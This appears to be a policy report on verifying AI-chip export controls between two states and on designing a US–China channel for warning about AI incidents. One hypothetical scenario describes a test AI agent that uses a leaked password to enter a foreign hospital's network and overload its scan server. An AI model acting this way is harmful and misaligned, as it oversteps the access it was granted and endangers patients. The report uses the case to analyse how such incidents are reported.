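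In 2007 the US Commerce Department began letting selected Chinese companies, called validated end-users, receive certain goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. It had not first agreed on those reviews with Beijing. That October the Chinese ministry barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked Washington to approve no more validated end-users until the two governments had settled the terms. GAO found that the Commerce Department tried to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap. The two governments reached a second classified agreement in January 2009, after which the reviews began, according to a later GAO update.

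Agreeing on procedures did not guarantee useful visits. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that while she was in government, the ministry routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

In October 2022 Washington attached a deadline. Its Unverified List names foreign companies whose reliability officials have been unable to confirm through a check. Exporters lose certain licence exemptions when they sell to a listed company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the new timetable:

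1. If a company does not complete a check within 60 days of the American request, officials add it to the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass without a check because the host government has not cooperated, officials begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List, the main American export blacklist.

On the same day officials added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, to the Unverified List and removed nine others they had verified. For organisations already listed, the second period began at once and would end on 6 December.

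The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) also made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible ground for putting a company on the Entity List. The committee that runs that list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A Chinese company could therefore face a lasting penalty because its government had refused a visit, even without evidence that the company had diverted anything. The bureau answered that it cannot prevent diversion at places it cannot check. Matthew Axelrod, its top enforcement official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) that officials would use the Entity List if a government's delay was "extreme enough".

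The deadline seems to have worked at first. On 16 December 2022, ten weeks after announcing the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because it had verified them. It also moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because their government had prevented timely checks. Chinese companies had a strong reason to press their ministry to allow visits, and the ministry had a reason to agree. But the removals are not evidence of how thorough the visits were.

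Washington later made the signal less clear when, in August 2023, it took 27 Chinese companies off a technology blacklist on the day it announced Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's trip to Beijing. The Washington Times (2023) called this a goodwill gesture. If companies come to think that they are taken off a list because of a diplomatic visit, they have less reason to seek a check.

### How many chips to inspect

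Half a day is enough for a useful check if the inspectors choose what to look at. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 chips really are missing. An inspector draws a serial number at random from the shipping list and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is there is 96%. The chance that all of *n* such chips are there is 0.96ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

Twenty checks give a chance of about 56%, and 74 give just over 95%. Making 74 checks in a four-hour visit leaves a little more than three minutes for each chip. The formula allows for drawing the same chip twice, but this makes almost no difference here. Smaller diversions are much harder to find. If only 40 chips were missing, the inspectors would need about 750 checks for the same 95% chance.

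The calculation works only if the inspectors choose the sample from the shipping list. If the company chose it, the company would show 74 of the 9,600 chips it still has, and the chance of finding a gap would be zero. The chance would also be zero if the inspectors picked chips from the racks, because the missing chips are not there.

They should also avoid checking chips in clusters. H200s usually come eight to a server, so the 400 missing chips might be 50 complete servers out of 1,250. An inspector who checked all eight chips in each of ten servers would cover 80 chips but have only a 34% chance of selecting a missing server.

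A company that knew in advance which serial numbers inspectors would check could borrow those chips back for the day, or it could copy a label to pass one chip off as another. Inspectors should therefore name the serial numbers only when they arrive, and read each chip's identifier electronically. A chip they can't find may be away for repair. If 400 chips were missing, 74 checks would reveal about three of them on average, and the inspectors could then ask for repair records or a full count.

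### Locating chips from a distance

A chip can also help to prove its location without a visit. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip returns the number signed with a private key (a secret code stored in the hardware), and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. Shenzhen is over 2,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make a distant chip seem near.

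This exposes little, since A learns only roughly where each chip is, not what it is computing. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine in Singapore reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that existing chips probably could not protect their keys against a capable government. They estimated that locating chips by timed signals was two to four years away. Avellar, by contrast, includes the method among those that Washington could put into use in about a year by building on security features that chips already have.

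The two estimates differ partly because they concern different opponents. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that might spend billions of dollars on cheating, whereas Avellar wants to make smuggling more expensive and accepts that some smugglers will succeed. Avellar's standard may be good enough against a trader who reroutes chips through Malaysia, but relying on it would be risky if A suspects B's own government.

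Timing would not settle the case of the 400 chips in any event. If the military laboratory is 20 kilometres from the declared site, moving the chips there would change the round-trip time by about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays would hide. A chip that does not reply may be in the laboratory, but it may also be broken or still in a warehouse.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips inside a data centre, and cameras and guarded exits can stop the owner from moving them between visits. Scher and Thiergart note that nuclear arms treaties have used similar monitoring at exits. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but so labour-intensive that officials should save them for high-risk exports. A remote video tour, in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, is cheaper, but a company could stage the tour or use AI to fabricate the footage.

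Inspection is also the most intrusive method. Inspectors may see how a company arranges its machines and who its customers are, and those with access to the computers could steal a model. B will want to limit where A's inspectors go and what equipment they bring.

Even if inspections of declared sites are honest, a company can evade them by using an undeclared site. Satellites are of limited help in finding such sites, because a data centre full of AI chips looks much like any other from above. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

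Even a perfect count would not show who is using the chips. A's inspectors would still find all 400 chips in their racks if the laboratory rented time on them through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such cloud access a "path of least resistance."

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose A monitors 200 sites in B, 10 of which are diverting chips. A's test, perhaps one based on signal timing, catches 90% of the sites that are diverting chips and wrongly flags 10% of those that aren't.

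| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not diverting chips | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Only 9 of the 28 flagged sites, or 32%, are guilty, even though the test seems accurate. Innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the guilty sites do. If A blacklisted all 28 companies, it would punish 19 innocent ones and still miss one offender.

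A second test of the same quality would help considerably. Applied to the 28 flagged sites, it would on average leave about eight guilty sites and two innocent ones flagged. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If both use the same faulty list of serial numbers, the second will tend to repeat the first's mistakes. Consistent with this reasoning, Avellar suggests using timed signals as the first line of detection and sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong. A flag is enough reason to question the company, but any penalty should wait until the company has answered.

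### Checking how models are made

Investigators have to rely on traces such as access logs to establish that someone has copied a model, because they cannot detect copying by counting. In accusations of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), they rely on records of suspicious queries.

For agreements about training, researchers have worked out more options. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a state has described its declared computing truthfully, and that it is not doing more computing in secret. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, the working paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

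- security features built into the chips, which could record their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Whistleblowing needs no new hardware, though its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States will probably still be able to evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

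The proposals concern thousands of chips running for months, so they would not help much in finding 400 chips. They are better suited to an agreement that limits large training runs.

Scher and Thiergart attach dates to some of the simpler measures. They rated all of the following as highly feasible, counting from November 2024:

| Measure | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
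| Inspectors count chips and check identifiers | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Under 2 years |
| Location by timed signals | 2–4 years |
| Chips or packaging that reveal tampering | 1–5 years |

These are rough judgements that assume strong political support. Governments have not given that support, so a registry or joint monitoring may not exist even though a year or two has passed.

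Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check what chips are doing. The operator logs every job, and inspectors re-run parts of some jobs in a data centre that both states trust, to see whether the results match. They then compare the chip time they can confirm with the total available. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of these, the other 200,000 are equivalent to about 278 chips running all month, which is too few for a large training run. However, re-running a job requires access to its code, which a government may guard as closely as its nuclear secrets, and the trusted data centre does not exist yet.

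Another option needs no access to code. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. The groups could still answer users' text queries, but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras. Existing equipment could be set up this way with small changes. However, new training methods that need less communication might eventually defeat the limit, and it could also hinder permitted work such as generating video.

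A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof box. The processor monitors or restricts the chip, and opening the box destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting another year. Each state would also have to believe that the other had not hidden a way to control the device, and that trust may be harder to achieve than the engineering.

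### Who should establish the facts

A can investigate alone, with B or through a neutral party. Acting alone is fastest because A needs no permission to examine its own export records or to use national technical means, such as satellites. But B can reject the conclusions as an accusation by a rival, and outside governments cannot easily judge them. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which they also call more adversarial than the other layers. End-use checks have part of the same problem because A's officials write the report, although B's government has to permit the visit.

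In a joint investigation, officials from both states would together draw the serial numbers to check, inspect the same racks and sign one record of what they saw. They could then agree that a chip was missing even if they disagreed about why. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for special-access visits when one side had concerns about a site. The disadvantages are that B can delay a joint visit and learns how A's inspectors work.

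A neutral investigator could examine secrets that neither state would show the other and report only its findings. This would be most useful for establishing who has been renting computing time, since an honest answer might require customer records. But no established body has both expertise in AI chips and the trust of Washington and Beijing. Avellar suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security accredit independent auditors, a system that would also have to be created. This could ease the bureau's staff shortage, but Beijing would hardly regard inspectors accredited by Washington as neutral. Both governments would have to approve the auditors and be able to dismiss them.

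A joint count is probably the best first step for the 400 chips, because it answers a simple question and need not reveal any company's code. State A would continue its own investigation in case State B refused. If every chip were in place, the states could then ask a neutral auditor to examine the customer records.

### Using intelligence without revealing its source

A can use an intelligence report to decide where to inspect, without showing B the report, and then rely on the inspection for evidence. Suppose the agreement allows A ten short-notice counts a year at any declared sites. A includes the suspected site among the ten, checks a sample of 74 serial numbers there and finds three chips missing. B's officials can check those three numbers without learning whether a satellite, an intercepted message or an employee made A suspicious.

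For this to work, A must also use some of its visits to inspect sites it does not suspect, and accept that many of these inspections will find nothing. If it went only where it had a tip, B would learn from each visit that it had a leak and could start looking for the source. A can also look for public evidence of what a tip reported, such as a customs entry or a commercial satellite photograph.

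Sharing intelligence with a neutral body can make an accusation more credible, but does not guarantee that the accused state will cooperate. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. The agency showed the images to its governing board in February 1993 and asked to inspect the sites. Because the agency had its own samples, the case did not rest on American intelligence alone. North Korea still refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

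Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an agreement could define a failure to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation. If B has promised to admit inspectors within five days of a written request and keeps them out for a month, A can prove that breach with the request and the dates, but it still would not know where the chips were.

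## Warning the other side about an AI incident

State A can take a week to find out where 400 chips went, but it has far less time to warn State B that an AI agent built by one of A's companies has broken into computers there, because B may have to decide within hours whether it is under attack. A notification channel is an agreed line, with named offices at each end, for telling the other government about an incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI, but they have published very little about how it will work.

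### The parts of a channel

The two governments first need a rule for deciding which incidents to report. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for a report is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on incidents with grave physical damage or heavy economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Karson and Koh propose a stricter threshold in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would count only a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and officials must mount "an urgent large-scale response".

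The choice of trigger matters for real cases such as the breach of the Australian health portal. OpenAI said that its model had entered non-public parts of the service but that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's trigger but probably not the other two. A trigger based on access will produce more messages, many of them trivial, but a duty officer can apply it at once. The amount of harm often becomes clear only later.

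A standard message form saves time and reduces translation mistakes. For an AI incident, the form might have fields for the start time, the network addresses involved, what the system appears to be doing, whether its operator has stopped it, and how the other side can protect itself. It should also have a field for what the sender does not yet know. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing classifications, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

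Each government needs an office staffed around the clock by people who can understand a technical message and may send one without waiting for a minister. The staff also need a rule for when to alert someone more senior. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A time limit needs a starting point. If the limit runs from when A's government learns of an incident, A can meet a one-hour limit even if the company responsible did not report it for a week. The receiving office acknowledges the message by confirming that it has arrived and that a named officer is reading it. B can acknowledge a warning without believing it. If B does not acknowledge it, A cannot tell whether B is considering the warning or has not seen it.

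After the first message, the sender should provide updates at fixed intervals and a final account once engineers know the cause. Both sides also need to agree on secrecy. Triolo thinks how long a US–China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A company will share less if it expects a rival government to publish its message or pass the technical details to its competitors.

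### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides called the talks constructive, but American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to American controls on chips.

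The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel lapsed after the change of US president mainly because both governments had staffed it with generalists, who had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. The staffing may be part of the reason, but a new administration might well have dropped better-staffed talks too.

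Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the result differently from the start. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (SCMP, 2026). The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Karson and Koh quote him as expecting discussions on it within four to eight weeks.

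The talks took about four months to arrange. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency's account mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

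The formal agreement came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. But the American text refers to "super intelligence" and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and gives the date as "in November 2026".

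The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference could affect which incidents trigger a warning. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing warning might argue that a fairly ordinary software agent was AI but not super intelligence.

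The two governments also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent mentioned specific dangers, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo presented the dialogue as part of a stable relationship between the two countries and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. Earlier that month, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that her own government had yet to set out a clear public agenda, which left many of the proposed topics to the Americans.

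### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

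The American accounts went further. Bessent said on 20 November that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major operation, and Xi did not mention military operations in his quoted remark about human control.

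On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). CNA noted that the White House had not yet released its account of the meeting. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and officials had been working on its agenda and participant list, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

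Just before Shenzhen, EconoTimes pointed out that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Bessent did not answer these questions in their remarks afterwards. EconoTimes also describes an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

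Some of the details may exist in private, since governments have good reason not to publish duty officers' phone numbers. But governments cannot keep the trigger for a warning secret from the companies that run AI systems, because those companies will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong.

The published facts show that the dialogue began inside the trade talks, with Bessent and He in charge. Both men can reach their presidents, and they meet often. However, the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part in the talks. The arrangement also puts AI warnings close to the dispute over chips, even though the American proposal left chips out. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Commerce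 Department announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

### Two designs from IAPS

The think tank IAPS has published two proposals for what the governments could build. One, a provisional design by Karson and Koh, is a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts between the two governments. Officials would use it for dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and thefts by third parties. They would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or debate AI policy, and would handle clearly hostile acts by the other state elsewhere. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep staff in practice.

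A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the line and how it operates. Karson and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. These activities need different speeds. Officials can hold a note about a newly discovered weakness in AI agents until the next regular exchange, but they need to send a warning right away if an agent is running out of control in a hospital.

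One option Karson and Koh suggest is for the State Department to run the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese end, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, or the regulator could run that end itself. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts first.

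The pairing is meant to close what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who understand the models are usually not the ones with the power to act. CAISI, for example, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but these are voluntary and it cannot order a company to do anything. It is also small and politically weak. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. With the State Department in the lead, CAISI would not have to handle the diplomacy, but the channel would still rely on it.

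Karson and Koh expect Washington to worry that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think this is less likely if both governments fear the same incidents. As evidence, they cite China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and the Trump administration's new interest in oversight after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. These are signs that both governments worry about AI, but weaker evidence that Beijing would keep answering during a quarrel over Taiwan.

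The second proposal is for a standing forum. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

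A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups. These would cover military and non-military matters and bring in technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The format follows the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, presumably including drones.

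Godek and Elmgren want the governments to introduce all this in phases. The functions suggest an order, since officials can hardly write a trigger before they agree on what an incident is, and they need an incident or an exercise before they have anything to review.

The forum would give officials somewhere to write the rules and discuss how a warning went, which the simpler design lacks. It would also be easier to disrupt, because it involves more agencies and includes the armed forces. If Beijing suspended the military subgroups in protest at an American visit to Taiwan, a warning about a hospital should still get through. The two governments could make this more likely by putting the emergency line in a separate written agreement, so that suspending the dialogue would not suspend the line.

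Xiao proposes starting smaller, with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could later become more formal. The governments could do this almost immediately. But unless they also agree on which incidents require a call and how soon it must be made, each official will have to decide whether a call is worth making.

### What Washington and Moscow built

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the best example of a channel that officials used every day. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, and they began work the following year. Staff are on duty around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

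Arms treaties added many more kinds of message. In the first twelve years of New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or about six a day. With that much traffic, staff learn their counterparts' habits and notice a broken line within hours. When Russia suspended participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required but said it would continue the launch notices, which a separate agreement covered. This is a reason to give an AI line its own agreement too.

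Karson and Koh base their staffing proposal on the American centre, which a State Department official directs with a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could also have a State Department director, with a deputy from CAISI.

The comparison with missile launches is weaker on what triggers a warning. A government knows about its own missile test well before the launch, but it may learn of an AI accident only when a company calls. A closer parallel is from 1971, when Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. But the armed forces owned those weapons, so each government could order its own people to report.

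In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended this system to computer networks, with three links:

| Link | Who used it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Each country's computer emergency response team | Regular exchange of information about malware and threats to important systems |
| Official | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Urgent questions about cyber incidents of national concern |
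| Political | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | A direct telephone line for managing a crisis |

Engineers could therefore discuss a suspicious program without involving the Kremlin, and senior officials had their own line if the matter became dangerous. The middle link also let the victim ask about an incident without waiting for the other side to admit responsibility. An AI channel should allow such questions too.

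The best-known use of the system shows how little a line can achieve when the sender accuses the other government of a deliberate act. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow about hacking aimed at the American presidential election. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but sent its substantive reply, a denial, only after Americans had voted. Karson and Koh's decision to keep such accusations off the AI line therefore seems sensible.

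### Calls that Beijing did not answer

Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001.

The Belgrade case closely resembles an AI accident. The US government said it had hit the wrong building and wanted to explain, but many people in China believed the attack was deliberate. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton until a week after the bombing. By then, crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

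The two defence ministries have had their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. According to Karson and Koh, setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. China left the line unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing never formally suspended the line, but cancelling related military talks over the Pelosi visit made it practically unusable.

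The equipment worked in these cases, so a better telephone would not have helped. Chinese officials may have lacked permission to speak before their leaders had chosen a position, and refusing to talk was also a way of showing anger. Giving duty officers standing permission to acknowledge a technical message might help with the first problem, because they could do so without expressing a view. Frequent routine messages might help with the second, because Beijing would have to break a visible habit to stay silent. Neither measure would guarantee an answer in a crisis like the one after the Belgrade embassy bombing.

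### An AI agent in a hospital

Suppose a company in State A is testing an AI agent with internet access. The agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter a hospital's network in State B. The two governments have a channel, and A must warn B within one hour of learning of such an incident. B must acknowledge the warning within half an hour, and A must send updates every four hours.

In one version, A's law also requires companies to report within two hours of noticing. In the other, A has no such law.

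| Hours after entry | With a duty to report | Without a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network. | The agent enters the hospital's network. |
| 2 | Its searches overload the server that stores patients' scans. The hospital turns ambulances away. | The same happens. |
| 3 | The company notices, stops the agent and saves its logs. | The company notices, stops the agent and calls its lawyers. |
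| 5 | The company reports to A's government. | A's government knows nothing. |
| 6 | A sends B the addresses, the times and the account that the agent used, and says the agent stopped at hour 3. | B traces the traffic to A and asks through the channel what is going on. |
| 6½ | B acknowledges and starts checking the hospital's logs. | A replies, truthfully, that it has no record of an incident. |
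| 10 | A sends its first update. The hospital has closed the account and restarted the server. | B's security officials conclude that A is lying and recommend blocking A's cloud companies. |
| 72 | A sends a fuller account of the cause. | The company tells A's government, which must now explain its earlier answer. |

If companies have a duty to report, A warns B six hours after the agent entered. The company takes three hours to notice and two to report, and the government takes one more to pass the warning on. An instant line between the capitals would save only that last hour, so A would save more time by requiring better monitoring and faster reports from companies. The existing defence line would be far slower, because a call that A requested at hour 5 would not take place until hour 53.

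The line also works in the version without a duty to report, but A's honest answer to B's question makes things worse because A's officials do not know what has happened in their own country. They would have done better to say that no company had reported an incident and that they were asking the owner of the addresses. They could use the addresses from B to find the cloud provider and then its customer, perhaps within a few hours.

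Karson and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for them to mature would take too long. The hospital case partly supports this, since B had somewhere to send its question even without a reporting law. But a government that cannot detect accidents at its own companies should avoid firm denials. A reporting duty would also leave gaps. Someone who downloads a free model and runs an agent at home may never notice that it has affected a hospital, and may not know whom to call if they do.

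### Why a government might keep quiet

A's lawyers may object that a warning admits fault, and that the hospital could use it to sue the company and B could use it to justify sanctions. The two governments can agree that a warning states facts without accepting liability, and that neither will quote it in public or in court. The hospital could still sue on the basis of its own logs.

Staying silent about an incident also has disadvantages. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for two days in April 1986, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Later that year, states agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. A state has the most reason to report an AI incident when the other side will discover it anyway, for example because a hospital's server has failed. It has much less reason to report an AI agent that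 entered the other side's systems quietly, did no damage and left hardly any trace. A government might report such cases only if it expects similar warnings in return.

Warnings can also reveal the sender's capabilities. B learns from a message about the hospital that A's companies have agents able to break into a foreign network, and roughly how quickly those companies detect a runaway agent. Chan suggested, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries could begin with limited technical exchanges that do not expose sensitive details. In the hospital case, A could name the account to close without describing the model or how the company trained it.

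This reply fails in one important case, where the agent used an unknown flaw in common software. B would need to know about the flaw to protect its hospitals, but its intelligence services could use the same knowledge to attack computers in A. A could tell the software's maker at once and advise B to switch off the affected service until a fix was ready. B would get less information than it wanted but could still protect its patients.

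Finally, a government could send a false warning. A might attack B's hospital on purpose and then report an accident, or invent an incident so that B disconnects a system it needs. A third party might also try to send a false message in A's name. Encrypted equipment and regular test messages should guard against impersonation. To protect itself from deception by A, B should be able to check the warning's contents. If A says that its agent used a particular account from a particular address until hour 3, B can look for that activity in the hospital's logs before it acts.

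B cannot tell from the logs whether A intended the damage. B should therefore treat the message as help with repairs and keep its right to investigate and respond. A plausible accident report might delay B's response by a day, which is worth accepting if the accident was real. If A reported a third such accident at B's hospitals within a year, B would have good reason to stop believing the explanation.

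## Consulting in private through a standing commission

State A and State B could spend weeks arguing over records, access and the wording of a licence to find out what happened to 400 chips, and an emergency line is no use for that. For half a century, Washington and Moscow took questions about treaty compliance to consultative commissions. These were standing bodies in which the two parties met in private, without a judge, and decided only by agreement. A delegation could explain itself, offer to change something or refuse. If it refused, the other side could keep asking, take the matter to its own leaders or leave the treaty.

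### Four commissions

The first of these bodies, the Standing Consultative Commission, came out of SALT I, a pair of agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for offensive missiles. The treaty's article on the commission, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), required it to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a delegation ask about something odd without alleging a breach.

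Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and its choice of advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could call an extra session, and the two could write to each other between sessions. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commission spent its first year mainly on detailed procedures for dismantling old launchers. The delegations had therefore agreed on several technical texts before they began to argue about compliance in 1975.

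Three later treaties set up similar bodies:

| Commission | Treaty | When it had to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | SALT I agreements (1972) | At least twice a year, and when either side asked |
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty (1987), which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | When either side asked |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START (1991), which cut long-range nuclear forces | When either side asked, with a faster procedure for urgent concerns |
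| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START (2010), which cut them further | At least twice a year, unless both sides agreed otherwise |

Most of the commissions' work was routine. The U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) lists some of the questions the START commission settled, such as how to confirm the dimensions of a submarine missile's first stage and whether diplomats could meet inspectors at the airport. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010) records that in 2012 the New START commission agreed on rules for tamper-detection equipment and for sharing data from missile tests. The New START commission could change the treaty's technical protocol by itself, but any change to the parties' substantive rights needed a formal amendment and the US Senate's consent.

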